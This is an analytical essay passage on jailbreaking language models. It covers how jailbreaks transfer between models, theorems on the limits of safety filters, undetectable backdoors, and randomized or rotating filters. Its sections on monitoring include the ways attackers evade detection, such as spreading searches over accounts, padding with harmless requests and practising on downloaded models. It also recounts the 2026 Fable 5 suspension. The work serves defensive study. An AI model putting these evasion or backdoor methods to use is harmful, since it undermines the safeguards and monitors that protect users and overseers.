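Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from 2026. About 53% worked on Qwen3 VL, a downloadable model, but only 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The Opus figure overstates transfer, because 44 of the attacks had originally succeeded against Opus itself, and at least half of those worked again. Excluding those 44, at most 1.7% worked. During the competition, 0.5% of all attempts on Opus had succeeded, so an attack that had worked on another model was up to about three times as likely to work on Opus as an average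 attempt. The average attempt is a low standard, though, because it includes participants' early and unfinished ideas.

An attack's success depended greatly on which model it came from. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. With so few attacks, each figure could be off by as much as 15 percentage points, but even the lowest is high. None of the attacks from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus, and those from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 worked on it between 1% and 5% of the time. Only attacks from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has the same developer as Opus, exceeded 10%, more than 20 times the rate for an average attempt.

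Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on well-protected models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. This may be true, but some of the asymmetry is arithmetic, as in the example of systems A and B. Opus is the hardest model to break, so attacks that work on it will tend to work well on easier ones. Participants could also adapt a method that had worked on one model to others, which would make the models' weaknesses look more alike than they are.

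Some methods worked on many systems. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker with such a template needs to change only a few words to adapt it to a new target.

### Later versions of the same model

A jailbreak that works across developers may still stop working when a developer releases its next model. Dziemian and colleagues ran their collection of attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been part of the competition. About 16% worked, compared with 45% on its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the improvement, because participants had developed some of the attacks on the older model. Even at 16%, an attacker who tried ten of the attacks at random would have an 83% chance of at least one working, assuming each succeeded or failed independently.

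A new version can also be stronger in only one subject. Timm and colleagues found ten expert combinations that were universal for biological weapons on Grok 4.3, but none on Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3. xAI may have added protection specifically for biology. If so, an attacker interested in explosives could have kept using the same methods.

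### Sharing and hoarding

The damage a transferable method does depends on who knows about it. LiFO's *«Βλέπω ό,τι χειρότερο έχει γεννήσει η ανθρωπότητα»*, a Greek account of a Guardian report, describes online communities with thousands of members who share jailbreak techniques. Some members want to make AI safer, some are curious or annoyed by the filters, and some have worse motives. It profiles one expert, Valen Tagliabue, who reports his discoveries to the companies so they can fix the problem.

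Other people keep their discoveries secret because, according to The Spokesman-Review, they fear a company will close the loophole before they can use it. They then depend on secrecy, as the developer does. They keep their method only until someone else finds it and publishes or reports it, and if it works on many systems, others can find it on any of them.

Researchers also withhold techniques, but for the opposite reason. In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), Icaro Lab, which carried out the poetry study, describes its template only in general terms and says it won't release its prompts or the models' answers. It wants qualified professionals to be able to reproduce the work without spreading the technique. This probably stops people who would only copy and paste, but it is less likely to stop a capable attacker, since the general idea of the poetry study is in its title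 and an AI model did most of the rewriting. Gray Swan published only 95 attacks from its 2026 collection, all on Qwen3 VL and all of which had failed on every closed model. It gave the full set to the British and American government institutes.

Secrecy also makes claims about jailbreaks hard to check. In July 2026 a prominent jailbreaker known as Pliny said he had a technique that worked on all models but was withholding it. Without a disclosure or an independent test, the claim is unverified. It also goes further than the results of any study described here. Poetry rarely worked on Anthropic's models, and the most successful template in the 2026 competition worked on nine of 13 models. To check Pliny's claim, a tester would need to know which models it covers, how many kinds of forbidden request the technique unlocks, and whether it has to be adapted to each model.

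### Searching where nobody is watching

An attacker who practises on a downloaded model has no account to lose, and nobody records his attempts. In CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, discusses jailbreaks that researchers found on small open models and that transferred directly to the most advanced systems. Fredrikson co-wrote the 2023 paper on optimised strings, so he may be referring partly to that work rather than a new discovery.

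His own company's competition shows that this approach doesn't always work. Attacks from Qwen3 VL succeeded between 25% and 64% of the time on many of the less well-protected models. An attacker who had practised on Qwen would need only two to four attempts on average to break one of them. Hiding how such a model's safeguards work would achieve very little, because the attacker would have done nearly all of his searching before the model's developer could see him.

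Against Claude Opus 4.5, the same preparation was useless. The attacker would have to search on Opus itself or on a closely related model such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, where Anthropic can monitor him. At the competition's success rate of 0.5%, he would need about 200 attempts on average. Secrecy can still slow him down, because he has to learn about the system by using it. If he succeeds, though, his attack will probably work on weaker models too.

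Developers can therefore gain more from secrecy if their safeguards differ from everyone else's. A company that puts a popular open filter in front of a popular open model gains little by hiding its choice, because attackers can practise on copies of both. Training its own filter and never releasing it makes practice harder, but the company can't be sure how much that filter differs from others. It could find out by regularly testing its system with jailbreaks that work on other developers' models. If many of them succeed, attackers can develop jailbreaks on those models and use them against the company's system, even if its design stays secret.

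## What theory says about incomplete filters and secrets that cannot be found

Testing a system with known jailbreaks shows only how it handles those jailbreaks. Computer scientists have proved more general results, but these seem to conflict. Some have proved that, under certain assumptions, any filter for harmful meaning must miss some of it. Others have proved that whoever trains a model can give it a hidden behaviour that no feasible search will find. A developer might hope to hide a safeguard in the same way.

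### Filters that judge meaning

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, distinguished filters that look for particular words from filters that judge what a text means or does. They applied Rice's theorem (1953) to the filters that judge meaning. The theorem implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every computer program, whether it behaves in a given way. A program may be harmless until some long calculation ends, and there is no general way to tell whether it ever will. A filter therefore can't recognise every piece of malware that a model might write.

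As Glukhov and colleagues admit, the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. It also applies only to filters that must be right every time. A filter could still be right about nearly all the programs people ask for, or it could block every program it can't analyse, though that would block some honest programmers' requests.

Their next proof covers texts of limited length and filters that check only the model's answer. It assumes that the model can put its answer into any code the user describes, and that a coded text is as harmful as the original if the user can decode it. If the publisher's chatbot writes that the roses bloomed early, a user who knows the code may read this as the name of the murderer. Any permitted sentence could be the coded form of a forbidden one, so a filter that has to block every coded form must block everything.

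But the reader has to tell the chatbot which code to use. A filter that reads the question and answer together, as Anthropic's newer ones do, might detect this instruction. Glukhov and colleagues accept that this proof doesn't cover such filters, and they did not consider filters that read a model's internal activity.

They also argue that a user can assemble harmful information from answers that are each harmless. Suppose the detective novel has six suspects, and a reader asks in five separate conversations what each of five suspects does in the last chapter. The chatbot can answer without mentioning the murder, but if all five are guests at a wedding, the reader can guess that the sixth is the murderer. A filter that checks each conversation separately would have no reason to block any of the answers.

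This argument applies to every kind of filter, but the user has to know which parts to ask for and how to fit them together, which may be the hardest step in a dangerous project. In the most extreme version, the model is allowed only two different replies, and the user extracts a forbidden answer one bit at a time. A 500-word answer has about 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits in a common encoding, so this bypass would take 24,000 exchanges, and the developer could notice the user during any of them.

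### Behaviours that training makes rare

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied safety training instead of filters. They describe a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. Before any prompt, the bad part has a weight α, which training can make tiny but, they assume, not zero. They also assume the two parts write differently enough to tell apart. On average, a sentence by the bad part gives at least β of evidence, on a logarithmic scale, about which part wrote it.

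Under these assumptions there is always a prompt of about

(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / β

sentences that makes the model behave almost as badly as the bad part alone, where ε is the remaining difference. The proof resembles updating a belief as evidence comes in. A model continues a text in the manner of what came before, so each sentence typical of the bad part multiplies that part's relative weight by at least about e<sup>β</sup>. This soon makes up for a small starting weight. In tests on Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated β at between 5 and 20. Even at 5, making the bad part a million times rarer adds fewer than three sentences to the prompt. Having the model write 1,000 answers and showing the user only the best-behaved one adds fewer than two.

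In an experiment with Llama 2 13B, a downloadable chat model, about three sentences were enough to bring out the bad behaviour, roughly as the theory predicts. But the bad behaviour was only being disagreeable, which is very different from giving accurate instructions for something dangerous. The researchers also couldn't separate out the bad part of a real model, so they used a specially trained model to represent it.

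The theorem doesn't cover separate filters, which might well block the prompt because its text is typical of the bad behaviour. It also doesn't apply to a behaviour that training has removed completely. A rarer behaviour takes a longer prompt to bring out, so limiting prompt length could help in principle. But β was about five times higher for the safety-trained model than for the version without this training. Safety training may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out, though Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture.

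### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Most filters are smaller and faster than the models they protect, because checking every message with an equally large model would be expensive. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study filters that run much faster than the model, can't see inside it, and have to let ordinary, varied prompts through. They assume that time-lock puzzles exist, which take a set amount of computing time to solve however many machines work on them. Under these assumptions, they prove that there is a model for which some harmful prompts can't be distinguished from innocent ones by any such filter.

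In the proof, an attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle and disguises the puzzle as ordinary variation in how people word their messages. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, but the filter does not, and it can't detect the puzzle without the solution.

Ball and colleagues constructed this model for the proof and acknowledge that its behaviour is contrived. An ordinary chatbot doesn't search its users' choice of words for hidden puzzles. The Quanta Magazine headline *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* therefore overstates the result. The theorem shows that some models have a hole that no filter much faster than the model can close, but not that every model has one or that an attacker could find it easily. Quanta also describes a later study that gives the underlying idea some practical support. In that study, the filters of several commercial chatbots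 passed disguised requests that the models behind them could understand.

This result doesn't apply to a filter as capable as the model, because such a filter could solve the puzzle too. Ball and colleagues reply that the developer would then need a way to make the filter safe, and might as well use it in place of the model. A developer might still pay for such a filter for a few very dangerous subjects. Anthropic uses its strong filter only on messages that a first check finds suspicious. A first check that saw only the text would miss the prompts in this proof, because they don't look suspicious, but Anthropic's reads the model's internal activity, and the theorem doesn't cover filters that can do that.

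Other theorems by Ball and colleagues apply even to filters with more computing power than the model, but assume the model works against its developer. If the model and the attacker use cryptographic keys, they can exchange messages that no practical filter will recognise. A filter that reads answers can also fail if the harm appears only when someone acts on them. For example, a model might write a complex business plan that saves money by subtly steering a company away from certain clients. These theorems have little bearing on the usual jailbreak, in which a user tricks a model that has no plan of its own.

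Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, looked for such limits in practice. They put filters around a range of models and found that harmful answers became rarer as the filters did more work, but never disappeared. This is weak evidence because they used keywords to decide which answers were harmful, so some of the answers that remained may have been harmless but contained those words.

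Proving that a bypass exists doesn't establish how hard it is to find. Anthropic's current filters are certainly incomplete, but testers have rarely got past them.

### Backdoors that no feasible search finds

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model and can trigger later. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a model for deciding on loans. The company plants a backdoor and then sells loan applicants advice on which minor details to change so that the model always approves their loans. The bank can test the model on as many past applications as it likes without noticing anything wrong.

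If the bank has only black-box access, the company can hide a backdoor in any classifier, under a standard cryptographic assumption. The proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid signature. No feasible amount of testing will find such an input, and someone who has seen several still can't produce a new one. An expert who reads the whole model might notice the part that checks signatures, but still couldn't trigger the backdoor.

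Hiding a backdoor from full inspection is harder. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that an inspector who has the whole model can run every test that an outsider can, and can also examine the model's internals. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a backdoor can stay undetected even then in two simple kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer of random features. The company can use the agreed training method and data and tamper only with the random numbers. With one of these backdoors, anyone who compares a single application before and after the change can reuse that change. Developers of modern models usually keep adjusting the random starting numbers during training, and the proof does not show that the backdoor would survive this.

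Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, extended the guarantee to neural networks in general, provided that developers obfuscate them. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. Honest developers would have to obfuscate their networks too, or doing so would look suspicious. For language models, the researchers also need a reliable way to hide messages in ordinary text. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) takes a more practical approach with modern image-recognition networks. Its backdoor withstood the defences tested, but there is no proof that it would survive every feasible inspection.

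Many real attacks use the simpler method of adding falsely labelled examples to a model's training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a backdoor planted only in this way can't be as hard to find as a cryptographic key. The model learned from labelled examples which inputs should trigger the backdoor, so a defender with full access and as many such examples can repeat the training and learn the same rule. A rule too hard for anyone to learn would also have been too hard for the model. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked and resisted reconstruction.

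The defender still has to obtain examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which may be difficult. An attacker can also avoid the limit by changing the model's weights directly. Kaneko notes that Draguns and colleagues did this with a language model in 2024. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) gives a more general result for backdoors with random triggers. With realistic limits on computing power, defending against these backdoors is easier than learning the model's whole function from examples, but defense is impossible for functions complex enough to support obfuscation.

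| How the backdoor gets in | Models covered | Tester with black-box access | Inspector with the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added signature check | Any classifier | Can't detect it | May notice it but can't trigger it |
| Tampered random numbers | Two simple kinds of network | Can't detect it | Can't detect it |
| Planting combined with obfuscation | Obfuscated networks, and language models under a further assumption | Can't detect it | Can't detect it |
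| Falsely labelled training examples only | Any model trained on them | Not covered by the proof | Can learn the trigger rule from enough examples |

### Why a hidden filter is weaker than a hidden key

The two groups of results are consistent, because in both the side that chooses the trigger has an advantage over the side that must recognise it. The dishonest company chooses a random key that the bank has to find, and an attacker chooses the wording of a harmful request that the filter has to recognise. A developer who hides a filter is therefore in the bank's position, not the company's.

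Guessing a 128-bit key takes about 2<sup>127</sup> tries on average. The company can make its key completely random because the backdoor has to respond only to people who have the key, whereas a safety filter has to respond to harmful requests from strangers, however they phrase them. An attacker already knows what he wants to ask and needs only a phrasing that the filter misses. If it misses one phrasing in 10,000, he needs about 10,000 independent tries on average.

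Keeping a filter's design secret doesn't change how many tries an attacker needs to get past it by trial and error, because that method doesn't require knowing the design. Secrecy only stops him from using the design to find a faster way. A more accurate filter raises the number of tries, but even a filter that missed one phrasing in a billion would be far easier to break than a cryptographic key. Goldwasser and colleagues similarly distinguish a classifier's natural mistakes, which anyone may be able to exploit, from a backdoor, which requires the key.

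A developer can't solve this by hiding a safeguard as thoroughly as a backdoor. Backdoors stay undetectable because practically no ordinary input triggers them, but a safeguard has to act on some ordinary users' requests to protect anyone. Anthropic expected the hidden safeguard in Fable 5 to affect very little traffic, but it would still often have acted on the requests of someone working on frontier AI.

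Keys can still protect part of a system. The publisher could give book reviewers a signed pass that lets them discuss the ending with the chatbot. Nobody could guess a valid pass, and the publisher could cancel one that leaked. But the chatbot would still have to detect that a request for the butler's diary is about the ending before asking for a pass, so a reader who disguised the request well enough wouldn't need one.

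The research on backdoors also implies that developers can't rule out a deliberate backdoor by testing a filter with jailbreak attempts, which only measures how often the filter makes mistakes. If a dishonest employee had planted a signature that switched off Anthropic's filters, the testers would almost certainly not have found it in 198,000 attempts, or in any number they could feasibly make.

### Filters that vary at random

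Since randomness makes keys strong, some researchers have tried adding it to filters. Yang (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, proposed randomizing both the training and the use of a filter, and reported better resistance in tests on spam and computer intrusions. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) also examines a defence with a random element, which the attacker may not know about. The filter then classifies borderline cases inconsistently, so an attacker who probes it may misjudge what it blocks.

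Fresh randomness also gives the attacker a new chance each time he sends the same message. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues call this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in. If a filter blocks a particular request 99% of the time, someone who sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting it through. A fixed filter with the same average accuracy would miss one request in 100, but repeating a request it blocked would never get that request through.

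Lucas and colleagues tested three randomised defences for image classifiers against attackers with full access to the defence. For two of them, reusing the same random noise protected about as well as generating fresh noise each time, although one of the two, a smoothing defence, had to combine about five noisy copies of each image to achieve this. The third classified 88% of manipulated images correctly with fresh noise and 67% with a single fixed pattern, but alternating among three patterns matched the result with fresh noise. Most of the protection therefore came from other parts of the defences, such as combining the results for several noisy copies.

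For hosted chatbots, attackers with black-box access matter more, and Lucas and colleagues cite earlier work in which randomness did help against them. An attacker learns less from a random verdict than from a fixed one, so he may abandon a promising phrasing after an unlucky block. But he can repeat each phrasing and average the results. By the formula for comparing two services, he needs about 80 tries of each phrasing to distinguish one that the filter blocks 80% of the time from one that it blocks 60% of the time. He then knows which phrasing came closer to passing. A fixed filter might have blocked both every time, leaving him unable to tell them apart. Randomness can thus give an attacker something like the confidence score that developers try to hide.

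A developer could prevent this by using a secret key to make the random choice depend on the exact text, so the same message always gets the same verdict. The attacker would then have to change a word or two for each try, which a program can easily do. Limiting the number of tries per account would protect the randomness better, because averaging requires many tries.

### Filters that change often

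Replacing the filter regularly helps most against a search that learns from earlier attempts, since the new filter may react differently to the same phrasings. It doesn't help against independent random tries. If each filter misses one phrasing in 10,000 and an attacker makes 1,000 random tries a day, the attacker will need about ten days on average to get through, whether the developer replaces the filter every night or never.

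The difference comes after he succeeds. His phrasing works against a fixed filter until the developer finds and blocks it, but if the developer changes the filter every night, it may stop working the next morning, and a month-long project would require several more searches. This helps only if the new filters make different mistakes from the old ones. If the developer trains them all on the same examples, they will probably miss many of the same phrasings. The filters also have to be equally good, because an attacker can save his failed phrasings and retry them on each new filter.

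A developer who has several good filters can usually do better by running all of them on every request than by picking one at random. Suppose two filters each miss 1% of phrasings, and their mistakes are independent. If the system picks one at random for each request, a patient attacker can eventually use any phrasing that either filter misses, which is about 2% of phrasings. If both filters check every request and either can block it, only 0.01% get past. The gain would be smaller in practice because real filters' mistakes overlap, but it doesn't depend on keeping the arrangement secret. Running both filters also takes more computing power and blocks more innocent requests.

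## The case for detection and repair

If every filter misses something, a developer has to plan for attackers who get through. People who prioritize detection and repair care less about what attackers can learn about a filter than about how soon the developer notices them.

Anthropic set out this position in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on 12 June 2026. The company suspected that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and expected that someone would eventually find universal ones. It therefore tried to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to add monitoring that would quickly detect and stop any successful attack. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed a similar change of aim for researchers. Attackers had publicly broken even some of the best defences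 within hours of release, so the team, which included Anthropic staff, suggested learning to block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

### Noticing a search while it runs

One blocked question about a software flaw could come from anyone, but several hundred versions of it from one account within an hour probably come from an automated search for a jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's automated search of February 2026 got past two leading filters but set off a great many flags in the process.

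Suppose a search triggers 500,000 flags before it succeeds, and the developer closes each account after 100. The attacker needs 5,000 accounts, which cost $100,000 at $20 each. If the developer closes accounts after 10 flags instead, the attacker needs 50,000 accounts, which cost $1 million. If the developer also checks identities, the attacker needs a different person's documents, or a convincing forgery, for each account.

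Strict limits also hurt honest users. A programmer who sends 200 requests a day, 2% of which the filter wrongly flags, collects 100 flags in 25 days. The developer can avoid closing her account by looking at the share of requests that the filter flags, which is far higher during a search. The attacker could hide by sending 49 harmless requests for every suspicious one, but his search would then take 25 million requests. At one cent each, that adds about $250,000 to his costs.

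Monitoring across requests requires the developer to store them. Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days when they use Fable 5, and acknowledges that this hurts its relations with them. When it learns of a new jailbreak, it can search the past month's conversations to see who else used the jailbreak and what they obtained. A patient attacker can partly escape this by spreading out his attempts. If he makes five a day for 100 days, the logs never contain more than about 150 of his 500 attempts at once.

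A developer can also look for groups of unusual requests from different accounts. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe how the Chinese security company Sangfor does this for a filter that it sells. A program represents the meaning of each conversation x as a list of numbers, φ(x), and finds the ten most similar conversations in the filter's training data, x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>10</sub>. The conversation's novelty score is its average distance from them:

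s(x) = (1/10) × Σ [1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x<sub>i</sub>))]

The cosine is 1 when two conversations have the same direction in this representation, so familiar conversations score close to zero. The program scores each training example against the rest, then keeps the conversations that score higher than 99% of those examples. It groups similar conversations together, and human analysts look at any group of at least 30.

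Automatic detection finds harmful subjects that the filter never learned about, such as gambling in requests to a bank's chatbot. Sangfor still relies on people to collect new jailbreak techniques from customers' reports, internal tests, research papers and security forums. Ming and colleagues consider automatic detection unreliable for these techniques because they vary so much.

### Where monitoring fails

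An attacker can spread a search over many accounts, some of them stolen, so that none attracts attention. The developer then has to use the wording of the requests, their timing or the payment details to work out that the same attacker is using the accounts.

An attacker can also search for jailbreaks on another company's model, or on one he has downloaded, and try only the successful ones on the monitored system. Gray Swan's competition showed that this works against many models but not against the best-protected ones. Where it works, he needs so few attempts that a rule closing accounts after 100 flags will never affect him.

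A developer that releases a model for download can't monitor its use or make people install a better filter. It can't recall the model either, since anyone who has a copy can keep it.

Even on a hosted system, detection often comes after the attacker has received an answer. Peng and colleagues therefore warn against relying on rapid repair alone when a single answer could cause serious harm. They expect rapid repair to work better when an attack requires many exchanges over a long period, because the developer may interrupt it before it is finished.

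### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. The same day, Davies wrote on X that he and a colleague at the UK AI Security Institute had needed only a few hours of access to develop a jailbreak that made the model give malicious answers to single questions. According to the technology news site The Stack, he added that after two more days of work, the jailbreak sometimes worked for several steps when the model acted as an agent. Davies did not call the jailbreak universal, and Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal one.

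Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, found another method. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials that a series of prompts had made Fable 5 produce information useful for cyberattacks. It was unclear whether Amazon had run the tests on its own initiative or at the government's request. Amazon did not respond when S&P Global (2026) asked for comment in July, so its account is known only secondhand.

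On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbidding it to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model without a licence. According to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times, the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called such use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

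The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused". A person familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5 and had not been told earlier of a threat to national security. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

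In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that administers export controls, told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he referred to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. S&P Global reports no technical findings from his testimony.

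Anthropic's claim that the finding was minor has some outside support. Anthropic gave Katie Moussouris, a well-known security expert, a copy of research on bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the researchers had asked the model to review code with known flaws. It refused at first, but they used a manual process with several steps to get it to write scripts for testing repairs. After reading the research, Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work, not a bypass. In an open letter against the export controls, dozens of experts noted that other models could reproduce the reported results.

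In Anthropic's own, more detailed comparison, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the one example exploit could reproduce it, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result. But even if the bypass gave attackers nothing new, the safeguard still failed to block something it was supposed to block, as Anthropic accepted when it trained a new filter against the technique.

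The government let a list of approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. Lutnick attributes the withdrawal to an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, according to a letter seen by Reuters and reported by DW. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that the exact terms are secret and that nobody has said what would cause the government to restore the controls. Users got Fable 5 back on 1 July, 19 days after losing it.

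Anthropic says its new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the remaining cases yield too little detail to help an attacker. It is the only source for both claims. It also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This would be stronger evidence if the public could read CAISI's own account.

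The episode is mixed evidence for detection and repair. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because it ran the model on servers it controlled. But in the public accounts, the warning came from Amazon's testers, not from Anthropic's monitoring. The repair, a new filter, also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming.

### The safety margin

Anthropic described the Amazon finding as a bypass that reached only into its safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that Fable 5's filters block on purpose. Suppose a filter gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and truly harmful requests score at least 70. If the developer blocks only requests that score 70 or more, a jailbreak that lowers scores by 20 points will get some harmful requests through. With a threshold of 40, the same jailbreak could lower a harmful request's score from 70 to 50,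 but the filter would still block it. A harmless request that scores 55 would drop to 35 and pass, but the attacker gains little from it.

A stronger jailbreak that lowered scores by 40 points would defeat this filter too. The margin protects only against small errors, and a jailbreak that makes a dangerous request look completely innocent may cross it in one step. But the margin does not depend on secrecy, because an attacker who knows exactly where the boundary lies still has to get a request past the whole margin.

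Anthropic's cybersecurity policy divides requests into four groups. The filters should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that both attackers and defenders do, such as developing exploits. Low-risk work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, makes up much of the margin, and the filters block a large fraction of it. The filters should allow clearly benign work, such as debugging, but sometimes block it too.

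Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The open letter's signatories recalled that the filters became a joke among security workers on launch day because they blocked basic defensive tasks. A wide margin can reduce security if defenders lose a useful tool while attackers switch to another model that gives the same help. A wide margin makes more sense for abilities that no other model offers. Anthropic later narrowed the margin for biology and expects to refine the cybersecurity filters too.

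### Repairing a filter from a few examples

How fast a developer can repair a filter depends partly on how many examples of a new jailbreak the repair requires. Peng and colleagues tested this with six jailbreak methods and three models (GPT-4o and two small downloadable ones). They gave the filter one successful example of each method, had another model write 1,000 variations per method, and trained the filter on these variations together with harmless questions.

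The share of attempts that succeeded fell by a factor of more than 240 for the same six methods, and by a factor of more than 15 for altered versions that the filter had not seen. When the researchers trained the filter only on repeated copies of the original examples, about 12% of all attempts still succeeded, compared with 1.3% when they used the variations. The filter refused hardly any more harmless questions than before.

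These are impressive results for so little information, but the researchers had chosen the altered attacks in advance. Real attackers would see that their method had stopped working and look for a change that restored it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew how the repair worked might design an attack to get around it.

Vendors report similar success. Unit 42, the research lab of security company Palo Alto Networks, built an automated search tool that got past AI models acting as filters about 99% of the time, using only the access an ordinary user has. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the lab says that retraining on the tool's discoveries can reduce this to nearly zero. A developer can therefore close the holes one tool finds, but a different tool may find others. *DARWIN* (2026) goes further by continually training a filter against an automated attacker that also keeps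 developing. The filter detected an average of 95.0% of unsafe inputs across nine tests, though a patient attacker could still look for methods among the remaining 5%.

Sangfor's experience is more realistic because the company repairs a filter that customers use. Once analysts confirm a new threat, they spend about two hours preparing examples and a description. AI models then write and check about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, and retrain the filter. The process takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 when people did most of the work. From April to June 2026, it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception used a language in which the AI models wrote poor training examples, so Sangfor's staff took over.

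Repair time starts only when analysts confirm the threat. Suppose attackers use a jailbreak successfully 200 times a day, and the developer discovers it after 10 days and repairs the filter one day later. The attackers get 2,200 harmful answers. Halving the repair time would prevent 100 of them, while halving the discovery time would prevent 1,000. For a company that already repairs filters within a day, faster detection helps much more than faster training.

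### Whether a repair works against new methods

Sangfor's successive versions show how little a repair may help with the next threat. Ming and colleagues measured each version with an F1 score, which is high only if the filter catches most harmful requests and most of the requests it flags really are harmful:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, and R is the share of harmful requests that the filter flags. The table shows the scores as percentages, in the order Sangfor dealt with the threats.

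| Threat | Original filter | Just before its own repair | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Five earlier repairs raised the score for mathematical notation by about 11 points, and the repair aimed at that notation raised it by another 28. The gains from earlier repairs lasted, however, with all six scores above 96 in the final version, because Sangfor retrains each version on the examples from every earlier repair. The repairs for the three jailbreak techniques (classical Chinese, role-play and mathematical notation) also worked against examples reproduced from published research, with scores between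 92 and 97 in the final version. A repair therefore seems to cover other examples of the same technique, but not a technique of a different kind.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) supports a similar conclusion, using ten months of jailbreaks and harmless conversations from 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the beginning and 5.5% nine months later. The researchers then retrained the detector every week, using its own verdicts as labels. At a setting that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, as many as when people labelled every example.

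This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. The same detector did much worse on two kinds of automated attack that were not in the data, catching only 10% and 14% of the attacks that produced harmful answers. Training a detector on its own classifications can widen such a gap, because the attacks it misses are then labeled as harmless requests in its training data.

Piet and colleagues therefore built a second detector that checks what a jailbreak does instead of how it is written. When a model gives a harmful answer, the detector separates the harmful question from the surrounding text, replaces it with ten other harmful questions and sends the resulting prompts to a small test model. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the text is probably a universal jailbreak. The detector caught 51% and 79% of the successful new attacks.

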